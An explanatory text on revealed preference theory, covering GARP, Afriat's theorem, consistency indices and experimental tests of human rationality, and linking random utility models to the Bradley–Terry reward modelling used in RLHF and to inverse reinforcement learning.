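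For the colleague, with A for Monday's lunch and B for Tuesday's, the inequalities are

- U_B ≤ U_A − λ_A
- U_A ≤ U_B + 2λ_B

For the consistent customer, the inequalities hold if U_A is 1, U_B is 0 and both multipliers are 1. For the inconsistent customer, the inequalities are U_B ≤ U_A − λ_A and U_A ≤ U_B − λ_B. Adding them gives λ_A + λ_B ≤ 0, which is impossible because both multipliers are positive.

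The right-hand side of each inequality describes a plane above the graph of bundles, and the utility of a bundle is the height of the lowest plane there. For x cups and y rolls, the colleague's utility function is

u(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 4 and 2x + y − 5

On Monday he had $5, so x + 2y was at most 5 and his utility could not exceed 1. His lunch gave him a utility of 1. On Tuesday the second expression could not exceed 0, and his lunch gave him a utility of 0. Each lunch was therefore the best he could afford that day. The minimum of several planes is always concave, so the method gives a concave function whatever the purchases were.

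We still have to show that suitable numbers exist whenever the purchases pass GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues prove this by sorting the bundles into levels. The top level contains the bundles to which the person has revealed no other bundle strictly preferred. We give these a utility of 0 and multipliers of 1, then work downwards, giving each new level a utility low enough to lie on or below all the planes so far. When the person bought a lower bundle, every higher one must have been too expensive, since otherwise the lower bundle would be in the same level or a higher one. The lower bundle's plane therefore slopes upwards towards the higher bundles, and a large enough multiplier makes it steep enough to pass above them. GARP also ensures that when the person bought a bundle, no other bundle in the same level was cheaper, so all the bundles in a level can have the same utility.

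It is surprising that the function in the theorem is concave, because GARP contains no assumption about mixtures. The previous section described a customer who likes coffee and sushi but dislikes having them together, with the utility function x² + y². She always spends all her money on whichever good is cheaper. The concave function x + y fits everything she could ever buy, but it gives 20 cups of coffee the same utility as ten cups and ten pieces of sushi, and she would much rather have the 20 cups. We could learn this by offering her only those two bundles. A shop can't restrict her choice in this way, because anyone who can afford both bundles can also afford every mixture of them.

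Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, notes that assuming a concave utility function predicts nothing about a finite list of such purchases beyond what non-satiation already predicts. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) notes that with infinitely many purchases, GARP still ensures that some utility function fits, but sometimes no concave one does.

### Measuring a violation

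GARP is pass or fail, so someone whose choices are inconsistent by a cent fails just as someone who chooses wildly does. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how close a person comes to passing. We count one bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which her purchases pass. The inconsistent customer spent $5 each time, and the lunch she rejected cost $4, or 0.8 of what she spent. If e is above 0.8, both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At 0.8 they become ties, which GARP allows, so her CCEI is 0.8.

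The *money pump index* measures what a trader who could buy and sell at both days' prices would earn from her inconsistency, as a share of her spending. He would buy Monday's lunch at Tuesday's prices for $4 and sell it to her at Monday's prices for $5. He would also buy Tuesday's lunch at Monday's prices for $4 and sell it to her at Tuesday's prices for $5. He makes $2 from the $10 she spends, so the index is 0.2.

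In this example her error is 20% by both measures, but they can differ. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives a case that we scale up to dollars here. A shopper spends $10 on each of two bundles, and the bundle she rejected would have cost $5 the first time and $8 the second. Removing the weaker link is enough to break the cycle, so the CCEI is again 0.8. The arbitrager profits from both links and makes $7 out of the $20 she spends, or 35%.

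Many studies interpret a CCEI of 0.8 as a person wasting 20% of her income. Echenique objects that waste implies she could have reached the same welfare for less, but no utility function fits her choices, so it is unclear what welfare means here. Polisson and Quah (2024) defend a more careful reading in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Whichever well-behaved utility function we attribute to her, on at least one occasion she could have reached the same utility for about 20% less. For some such function, she could never have saved much more than that. The CCEI therefore describes her worst purchase under the most favourable interpretation, not the share of her total income that she wasted.

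The index can also be a poor way to compare people, because it depends on the worst case. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each make ten purchases. Alice follows one set of tastes nine times and a very different set once, while Bob alternates between the two. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, but the *Houtman–Maks index*, the largest share of a person's purchases that pass GARP together, is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.

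*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using GARP to check language models and notes a further trade-off between the CCEI and the money pump index. The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP is violated, if one of the comparisons is an exact tie. The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, but it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

### What the purchases leave open

Afriat's theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but many functions usually fit the same purchases. If we set the colleague's second multiplier to 3 instead of 1, the Afriat inequalities still hold and his utility function becomes

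v(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 4 and 6x + 3y − 15

Both functions explain both of his lunches, but they disagree about lunches he has not bought:

| Lunch | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Six cups, no sushi | 2 | 2 |
| One cup, four rolls | 1 | 3 |

He prefers the six cups according to u and the lunch with sushi according to v, and his purchases do not show which is right. More purchases would rule out some of the candidates, but even if an observer recovered his entire ranking, the utility numbers would still be only ordinal. The same limit applies when engineers use Afriat's theorem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring the goal behind observed behaviour.

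The observer also needs to know the prices. Chen, Liu and colleagues say in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) that these are often hard to determine from shop data. One earlier study assumed that every consumer paid the same price for an item, and another that everything in a category cost the same. Chen and colleagues had supermarket records detailed enough to calculate separate prices for each shopper.

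Another problem is that the standard test takes a person's income to be whatever they spent, which Echenique calls questionable in some cases. A supermarket's records cover only part of a household's budget. Polisson and Quah argue that the test still makes sense, because a sensible shopper would not overpay for her groceries when she could spend the difference on something else. Their argument requires that her ranking of groceries does not depend on what else she buys.

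Finally, the observer has to know which options were available. If the lunch counter had only one cup of coffee left on Monday, the inconsistent customer could not have bought two, so her choice that day doesn't show that she preferred Monday's lunch to Tuesday's. There is also no contradiction if her tastes changed overnight. An observer who sees only prices and purchases would call her irrational in both cases.

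### Could a random shopper pass?

Passing GARP is weak evidence that someone maximises utility if almost anyone would pass. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects someone who is not maximising utility. To calculate it, we need to assume how such a person behaves, usually that they choose at random from the bundles that use up their budget.

With the two lunch budgets, a random shopper fails the test only by buying fewer than 1⅔ cups on Monday and fewer than 1⅔ rolls on Tuesday. Each of these ranges covers a third of that day's budget line, so the chance of both is one in nine. This gives the test a power of 11%, and a random shopper passes 89% of the time. If 95% of real customers passed, the theory would have done only slightly better than chance. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called *predictive success*, which subtracts the random pass rate from the real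 one and would be 0.06 here.

The test's power increases with the number of purchases, because more purchases create more opportunities for a contradiction, but it tends to fall when there are more goods. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that if the number of purchases is fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share of possible behaviour that fails GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows.

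The reason is that someone who spreads her money over many goods pays roughly average prices. A cycle requires that she could have afforded each bundle when she bought the one before it. Crawford and Tian show that for at least one of these steps, prices relative to her budget were higher on average at the earlier purchase than at the later one. She could then have afforded the later bundle only if it consisted mostly of goods that were exceptions to this average difference. This happens often with two goods, but with fifty it is about as unusual as getting nearly all heads in fifty coin tosses.

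Crawford and Tian simulated shoppers who choose at random, with prices that vary as much as those in American grocery data. With ten purchases, more than 90% of this random behaviour passes the test once there are nine goods. When the number of purchases rises to fifty, 95% still passes by the time there are twenty goods, far fewer than the thousands a supermarket sells.

Researchers can recover some of the test's power to detect random behaviour by assuming that people rank the goods in one group, such as drinks, independently of what they buy from other groups. With 24 goods and ten purchases, almost all random behaviour passes the ordinary test. If the goods form six groups of four, at most about 7% passes the stricter test. But a person with consistent preferences may fail the stricter test because they like certain drinks with certain foods.

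Low power also makes people with different preferences look alike. In *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, Seror (2026) studied purchases from 480 American households. When the purchases of two households were pooled and treated as one consumer's, they passed GARP 99% of the time. But when Seror sorted the households into groups whose combined purchases had to pass, two households were in the same group only 37% of the time on average. Most pairs had passed because their budgets gave them little chance to contradict each other.

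### Is choosing the same as preferring?

Everything so far has treated a choice as evidence of a preference. The economist Amartya Sen (1973) objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that the two are different. Older economic theory used people's preferences to explain their choices, but in revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* puts it, choice comes first and a preference is only a formal way of representing it. On this view, a woman who gives up her lunch hour out of duty to a friend is maximising her own utility, provided she is consistent. *Rational fools* criticises this as "definitional egoism" because it makes everyone an egoist by definition.

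Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. His example is a dinner guest who likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. She takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. From these choices alone, she seems to prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing.

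Defenders of revealed preference reply that they use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern in behaviour, not as a claim about what goes on in anyone's head, and that it is useful if it predicts what people will buy. They can also describe the guest's options more precisely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts, so she has not contradicted herself. But if we may redescribe the options whenever choices seem to conflict, nobody can ever fail the test of consistency. To decide which differences count, we have to know what matters to the guest, which is the outside information Sen said we need.

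Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, concludes that modern revealed preference theory partly escapes the objection, but the objection still applies outside consumer choice and markets. One reason is that people's preferences can be incomplete. If the person who could not compare losing the pyramids with losing the giant panda were forced to pick one, an observer would record a preference she does not have.

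## Do people choose as if they maximised a utility function?

In a laboratory, researchers set the prices and the budget, so they know exactly which options a person turned down. They can also collect dozens of choices in one sitting, which leaves little time for tastes to change and makes inconsistent choices easier to detect.

### Twenty-five budgets each

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a budget line and clicked on a point to divide an allowance between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. The accounts worked like two goods, and the slope of the line set their relative price. A cautious person would put equal amounts in both accounts, while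 someone who cared only about the average payout would put everything in the cheaper one. Both would pass GARP, the test of whether any utility function fits a set of choices.

The Dutch sample's average CCEI, a score from 0 to 1 for how nearly choices pass GARP, was 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 budgets. Among the Dutch participants, scores were 3.3 percentage points lower for people with low incomes than for people with high incomes, 2.6 points lower for less educated people than for more educated people, 2.4 points lower for women than for men, and 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger people.

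Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the household's money. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, those with consistency scores one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth on average. Controlling for income from earlier years barely changed the estimate. Because wealth depends on many decisions over many years, they conclude that the experiment measures an ability that matters outside it. But their main sample had only 517 households, and the estimate is imprecise. It is also unclear whether consistency leads to wealth or wealth to consistency, because people with more money to manage may get more practice at problems like these.

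Consistent choices can still be bad ones. Twenty-nine participants put nearly all their points in the same account in almost every round, which is perfectly consistent because it maximises the utility function u = x, where x is the amount in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever the favoured account was the more expensive one, these participants could have had more money at the same odds by switching. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each person's record with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped. Someone who cares only about amounts and odds should still look consistent in the combined record. The average consistency score fell to 0.733.

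### What a third good can show

A person's choices can be consistent when compared two at a time but still form a longer cycle, like those of the drinker who bought coffee, then tea, then juice. An experiment with only two goods cannot detect such a cycle, but some theories of choice under risk predict them. In regret theory, for example, how much someone likes an option depends on what she would miss by taking it, so she can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

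In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) looked for these cycles by asking 168 students to divide each of 50 budgets among three equally likely outcomes. Only 27 students (16.1%) passed GARP, although 63.1% scored above 0.95. Every student who failed had made at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other. For all but four students, removing these direct contradictions required shrinking the budgets by exactly as much as removing every cycle. Theories that give up only transitivity therefore cannot explain these students' mistakes.

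The third good also makes it easier to find out which axiom fails. Dembo and colleagues applied three requirements, each stricter than the last:

| Requirement | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some utility function fits the choices | 63.1% |
| The function also respects monotonicity | 28.0% |
| The function also has the expected utility form | 16.1% |

*Monotonicity* here means preferring better chances of more money. A student violates it if she buys fewer tokens for the cheaper of two equally likely outcomes than for the more expensive one. By swapping the two amounts, she could get the same chances of the same prizes for less money, so economists usually regard such a choice as a mistake whatever her attitude to risk.

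The last row adds independence, the axiom that Allais's experiments had called into question. At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of students fail even without independence, and only another 12% fail when it is added. For 85.1% of students, the shortfall from completeness, transitivity and monotonicity together was larger than the extra shortfall from independence. This is awkward for the many theories that economists have developed since Allais, most of which relax independence and keep the other axioms. Dembo and colleagues cite a related analysis of the same data by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, in which expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in choices and rival theories captured 85.2%.

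Those rivals may do better in other experiments, because several of them concern how people treat very small or very large probabilities, and every probability in this experiment was one third. In a smaller group of 46 people who faced unequal probabilities, Dembo and colleagues found that independence failed about as badly as the other axioms.

Crawford and Tian showed that adding a third good makes GARP easier to pass, but it also makes it harder to come close to expected utility by chance. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who respected monotonicity and otherwise chose at random. More than 80% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two goods, compared with just over 20% with three. Each student faced 50 budgets, which makes up for the weaker GARP test.

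People rarely know the odds when they make real decisions. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an older experiment in which 154 people knew the probability of one outcome but not of the other two. Twenty (13%) passed GARP, and overall the participants were about as consistent as people who knew all the odds. However, some people avoid bets with unknown odds, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961, and here a model that allows for this fitted them better than expected utility did. Expected utility had a fit score above 0.9 for 28.6% of participants. Choosing the better of two alternative models for each person raised this to 50%.

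### Is consistency a trait?

If some people are more rational than others, those who choose consistently in an experiment should also shop consistently. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Each customer made 22 choices between two accounts, much as the Dutch participants did, and the researchers also had records of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months.

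The average consistency scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Simulated shoppers who chose at random seldom scored above 0.9 in either setting, so both tests could detect random behaviour. But people's scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket, and the same was true of three other indices of consistency.

Noisy measurement probably doesn't explain why the experimental and supermarket scores look unrelated. Two unreliable measures of the same trait can look unrelated, and the supermarket scores are noisy, with correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 between shoppers' scores in different years. In a second experiment with 302 people, Chen and colleagues compared choices about risk, sharing money with a stranger, and food, and found correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. If a single trait were behind all these figures,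 a rough calculation puts the correlation between experiment and supermarket at about 0.2, which would have been easy to detect with more than a thousand people.

Different factors also seem to affect consistency in the supermarket and in the experiment. Frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. People who did well on a reasoning test made fewer choices in the experiment that passed up money they could have had, but they were no more consistent in the supermarket. Some of the supermarket inconsistency may not be a mistake, because shoppers' tastes shifted towards vegetables in spring. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is a set of skills, much as psychologists now divide intelligence into several abilities.

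On this reading, the Dutch experiment may have measured skill with abstract problems about money. Such a skill could plausibly help people save and invest without making them better at buying groceries. The wealth result would still hold, but it would not justify calling someone rational in general, or trusting her choices about food because she chose well between investments.

Chen and colleagues also used a stricter test, checking whether a person's score was higher than it would be if her spending shares were shuffled between budgets. By this test, 77% of people approximately maximised utility in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. The average scores were nearly equal despite this difference because supermarket prices gave shoppers fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Two earlier supermarket studies reported average scores of 0.976 and 0.99, which are higher than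 in most experiments but may be due as much to the budgets as to the shoppers.

### Departures in a particular direction

Some inconsistencies in people's choices are random slips, but others go in the same direction for many people. Psychologists have found this second kind mostly by changing something that should make no difference, such as who owns an object or how a question is worded. Budget experiments miss most of these effects because they present every choice in the same way.

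People tend to value an object more once they own it, which is called the **endowment effect**. In an experiment published in 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants at random and let them trade with the others. Owners and non-owners should have liked the mugs equally on average, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did, because owners asked for more than the others would pay.

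In 2005 Plott and Zeiler argued that this gap between selling and buying prices came from participants misunderstanding the procedure. *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) reports a failed attempt to replicate their result, in which the gap for mugs persisted. Experience seems to reduce the gap, since John List found a smaller effect among people who trade often. Its cause is less clear. One theory is that people feel a loss when they give up something they expected to keep, but the only attempt to replicate a main experiment behind this theory failed, according to FORRT's entry on *Expectations as Endowments* in an online atlas of replications.

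**Preference reversals.** Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 students to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, and the other offered a larger prize with a lower probability. A pair that several experiments have used is:

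- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. If a student sincerely prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier bet at $5, she values the riskier bet more, which contradicts her choice of the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. Researchers have since reproduced the pattern many times, and it is among the most reliable of these findings.

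How a choice is framed can change how attractive an option seems. A bet that pays a prize or nothing is plainly better than one that pays the same prize or loses a small sum. Yet people who see only one of the two tend to rate the second more highly, perhaps because the small loss makes the prize look large. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes three questions of this type from the psychologists Stanovich and West. In all three, people rated the version without a possible loss lowest, and they did so again when asked in a later survey.

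Framing is central to prospect theory, proposed by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by the total they end up with. According to IPS News' *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), a team led by Kai Ruggeri repeated the original experiments in many countries. All the results held in Australia and Hong Kong, but only 77% did in Bulgaria and Chile, where the samples were smallest. Ruggeri stressed that the results describe tendencies, so a given person may not show them.

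**Arbitrary anchors.** Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked people whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits were willing to pay more. This result has held up less well than the others. When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to repeat it with common market goods, the anchors had only a very weak effect, according to Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*.

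Ariely and his co-authors called the pattern they found "coherent arbitrariness". An arbitrary number influenced the first price a person gave, but her later answers still responded sensibly to changes in quantity and quality. Such a person could pass GARP perfectly, yet she might have made a quite different and equally consistent set of choices if she had started from another number.

### How much do the mistakes cost?

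Defenders of the standard model reply that most violations cost people little money. In the Dutch experiment, a round could pay at most €25, and only one round in 25 counted. Wasting 12% of a budget therefore cost a participant no more than about 12 cents on average, and few people would think hard to save that much.

Small mistakes also do little harm because utility is almost level along the budget line near the best bundle. The lunch customer's best bundle for $100 was 20 cups of coffee and 12 boxes of sushi. If she bought 22 cups and 11.2 boxes instead, her utility would fall by as much as if she had 33 cents less to spend.

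This defence works better for her welfare than for predictions of what she will buy. If she chose 30 cups and 8 boxes, she would drink 50% more coffee than she should, but the mistake would cost her only the equivalent of $7.79. Measured in money, her choice would be 92% efficient, yet a shopkeeper who relied on the model would order far too little coffee.

The low stakes also limit what the experiments can show. People may take more care over a mortgage than over 12 cents, but mortgages are also harder to understand and offer less practice. If the link between consistency and wealth reflects ability, some people who lose a few cents through mistakes in experiments also make expensive mistakes elsewhere.

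### Predicting imperfect people with a perfect model

The other defence is that the model predicts well even though few people satisfy it exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, tested this idea with Chronos-2, an Amazon forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series. They created 50,000 artificial consumers, each with a history of 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, a program divided the budget at random, redrawing any division that would make the history violate GARP. They used 40,000 of these histories to fine-tune a small part of Chronos-2 and the rest to check its progress.

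They then tested it on the 154 people from the experiment with partly unknown odds, of whom only 20 had passed GARP. The model predicted each person's next choices from her first 35 choices and the prices she would face next. The adjusted model's error was 31% lower than the original Chronos-2's for the next choice and 17 to 18% lower over the next five, ten or fifteen. Over ten choices, it predicted the choices of 121 people better than the original did, and those of 33 people worse.

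The predictions were somewhat better for the people who had passed GARP, but the model also helped with most of those who had not. The correlation between a person's CCEI and the accuracy of the predictions was 0.46, which Aguiar and Kashaev consider too weak to decide whom to use the model on. They also have doubts about the index, because Nitsch and colleagues reported in 2022 that it is very sensitive to the design of the experiment. They recommend using the adjusted model for everyone.

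It is less certain that the model learned rationality. All the artificial consumers spent exactly their budget, so the model could also learn from their histories that people can afford less of a good when its price rises and that spending more on one good leaves less for the others. Even someone who divides her money at random obeys these rules. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses, but not with a version trained on artificial consumers who spent their whole budget but could violate GARP. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from consistent preferences and how much from the budget rules.

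## How do AI developers estimate utility from noisy choices?

A person offered the same two lunches on different days will not always pick the same one. A test such as GARP can only treat a change of mind as a tie or a contradiction. But a customer who picks ramen over sushi on 75 days out of 100 probably has a clearer preference than one who picks it on 51. To use these frequencies, economists and AI developers add random noise to the utility function.

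### Utility plus noise

In a *random utility model*, the utility of an option is U = v + ε, where v stays the same from day to day and ε changes with every choice. The ε term stands for mood, weather and anything else the observer cannot see. The person picks whichever option has the highest U at that moment.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published an early model of this kind in 1927. In the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo traces the idea to Thurstone's research on food preferences. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from the probabilities instead. His rule gives each option a positive weight, and the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total weight. If ramen has a weight of 3 and sushi a weight of 1, the customer picks ramen 75% of the time.

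The textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) describes how others connected Luce's rule to utility. Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that the rule is consistent with utility maximisation. Marley found a distribution of noise that produces the rule, and in 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden proved that only that distribution does. Before the Bay Area's rail system was built, McFadden also used the model to predict how many people would ride it.

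Psychologists and economists interpreted the noise differently. Psychologists saw choice itself as random, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for the two economists' Nobel prize. McFadden instead assumed that each person knows exactly what she wants, and that her choices look random only because the analyst lacks information about her and her options.

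### From Gumbel noise to the logit formula

The distribution Marley found is the *Gumbel* or extreme value distribution, in which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. We can see why it leads to Luce's rule by treating the choice as a race.

For each option, let T = exp(−U). The option with the highest utility has the smallest T. Substituting U = v + ε into the Gumbel formula shows that the probability that T is greater than t is

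exp(−t · exp(v))

This is also the probability of waiting longer than t for an event that happens at random at a constant rate of exp(v). Picking the option with the highest utility is therefore like waiting at a stop for several bus lines whose buses arrive at random, and taking the first one to come. If one line has three buses an hour and the other has one, the first bus will belong to the more frequent line three times in four. In general, the probability that a line comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so

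P(A) = exp(v_A) / [exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + …]

Economists call this the *logit* formula, and machine learning researchers call it the *softmax*. Luce's weights are the values of exp(v). If the noise has a scale of σ instead of 1, we divide every v by σ. As σ approaches zero, the person always picks the option with the highest v, as in the standard consumer model. As σ grows, she comes closer to picking at random.

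### Two options at a time

With only two options, the logit formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B)))

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this version in 1952, and the *Bradley–Terry model* is now the standard way to learn from human comparisons of AI outputs. In this model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the difference between their utilities.

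Suppose the customer picks ramen over sushi 75% of the time and sushi over a sandwich 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 for ramen over sushi and 1.5 to 1 for sushi over the sandwich. Utility differences add up, so the odds multiply, which makes the odds 4.5 to 1 for ramen over the sandwich. The model predicts that she will pick ramen about 82% of the time, although she has never been offered that choice. If all three lunches were on the menu, she would pick ramen 64% of the time, sushi 21% and the sandwich 14%.

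The prediction depends little on the Gumbel distribution here. Assuming normally distributed noise instead gives the *probit* model, which also predicts 82%. Developers prefer the logit formula mainly because it is easy to calculate, while probit probabilities for more than a few options require simulation.

### Fitting a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which answer in each pair is better. The developer then trains a *reward model* to score answers so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the scores, predicts these judgements. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model processes the prompt and the answer, and an added final layer turns its internal representation of the text into a single number r. Koyejo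 notes that these developers use "reward" for what economists call utility.

For each comparison, the training procedure calculates the loss

−ln P(chosen over rejected)

and adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. This is *maximum likelihood*, the search for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The loss is 0.29 if the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 75%, and 1.39 if it gave it 25%.

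Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Say 100 people compare two answers and 75 choose the first. If the model gives the first answer a probability p of being chosen, 75 comparisons each widen the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − p, and 25 each narrow it in proportion to p. These changes cancel out when p is 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

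A neural network computes the scores from the text, so the same adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers, including ones nobody has compared. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, fits the same formula without a separate reward model.

People can also rank several answers at once. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, they pick the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on, with the logit formula giving the probability of each pick. The lunch customer would rank ramen first, sushi second and the sandwich last with a probability of 64% × 60%, or about 39%. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng built a training method around models of ranked choice and tested it on three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It consistently outperformed competing methods, which suggests that reducing a ranking to pairs loses useful information.

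### What the scores mean

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, given the model's assumptions. In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between utilities are identified. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no special meaning. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, the developer could also add a different constant for each prompt without changing the predictions. So a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a piece of code that scores 3.

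Developers also can't separate the size of a utility difference from the amount of noise using choices alone. A difference of 1.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a difference of 2.2 with a noise scale of 2. *Logit with multiple alternatives* therefore fixes the scale at 1 by convention. This is harmless within one set of choices but can mislead when we compare two. Suppose one group of people picks the better of two answers 75% of the time. A second group has the same utilities but reads carelessly, which doubles its noise, so it picks the better answer 63% of the time. A developer who sets the scale to 1 for both groups would conclude that the second sees only half as much difference between the answers.

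Afriat's method recovered only a ranking. Here the gaps between scores also matter, because squaring the scores would change the predicted probabilities. This extra information comes entirely from the noise in people's choices. If the customer chose ramen every day, a larger gap would always fit her choices slightly better, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap would grow without limit. The gaps therefore measure how reliably people choose one option over another, which may differ from how much they care which one they get.

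### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce started from the assumption that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, which is known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). The logit formula has this property because the ratio of P(A) to P(B) contains only v_A and v_B. IIA is convenient for forecasting because an analyst can estimate from existing options how much price and travel time matter to people, then use the formula to predict demand for a new option (University of Chicago, *Conditional Logit Models*, 2023).

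The same notes describe McFadden's example of how this goes wrong. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. But the logit formula must keep the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1. Since the two buses are equally attractive, it predicts that the share of commuters who drive will fall to a third, with another third on each bus. Gérard Debreu pointed out this kind of problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book.

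The mistake is to assume that the noise is independent between options. Anything that makes a commuter favour the red bus one morning, such as heavy traffic or a broken car, also makes the blue one more attractive. *Nested logit* avoids this by grouping similar options, so that commuters choose first between car and bus, and then between colours. *Mixed logit* averages the formula over people with different tastes. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that it can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as we like, although the calculations usually require simulation.

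Similar options also cause problems when people see only two at a time. Suppose the blue bus is always a minute faster than the red one. Almost everyone would choose blue over red, since nothing else differs. But a minute hardly matters to someone deciding whether to drive, so people still choose each bus over the car about half the time. No Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three comparisons, because if each bus is chosen over the car half the time, the model has to give both buses the same score and predict that people choose blue over red only half the time.

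### Choices that lead to other choices

A driver's route is a series of turns, and each turn affects which choices come next. Economists infer preferences from such sequences with *dynamic discrete choice* models, while AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields independently developed nearly the same mathematics.

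Both describe the decision-maker's situation as a *state* s, such as a junction, where she picks an action a, such as a turn. The action gives her an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to a new state s′, possibly by chance. Its total value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · (average of V(s′))

where V(s′) is the value of being in the next state and β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's model by adding Gumbel noise to the value of each action. The probability of an action is then the logit formula again, with Q(s, a)/σ in place of v. The value of a state also has a simple form:

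V(s) = σ · ln(sum of exp(Q(s, a)/σ) over all actions)

A driver can turn left onto a single route, or right towards a second junction where two routes split. All three routes take 10 minutes in total. If each minute lowers her utility by one unit, σ is 1 and there is no discounting, turning left is worth −10 and turning right is worth −10 + ln 2. The extra ln 2 is the benefit of deciding later, when she will know which of the two routes suits her better that day. She turns right two-thirds of the time and takes each route a third of the time. If the two routes on the right share all but the last street, the red bus problem recurs and the model overstates how often she turns right.

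AI researchers derived the same formula by a different method, *maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010. The analyst adds up features of a driver's observed routes, such as minutes on motorways or the number of sharp turns. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same average totals, and the method selects the most random of them to assume as little as possible beyond the data. Ziebart solved this constrained maximisation with Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature. The multipliers are the weights in the driver's reward function, and the solution is the softmax rule.

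To find the weights, a program repeatedly predicts how drivers with the current weights would behave and compares their totals with those of real drivers. If real drivers spend more time on motorways than predicted, the program raises the weight on motorways. Maximum likelihood leads to the same adjustments.

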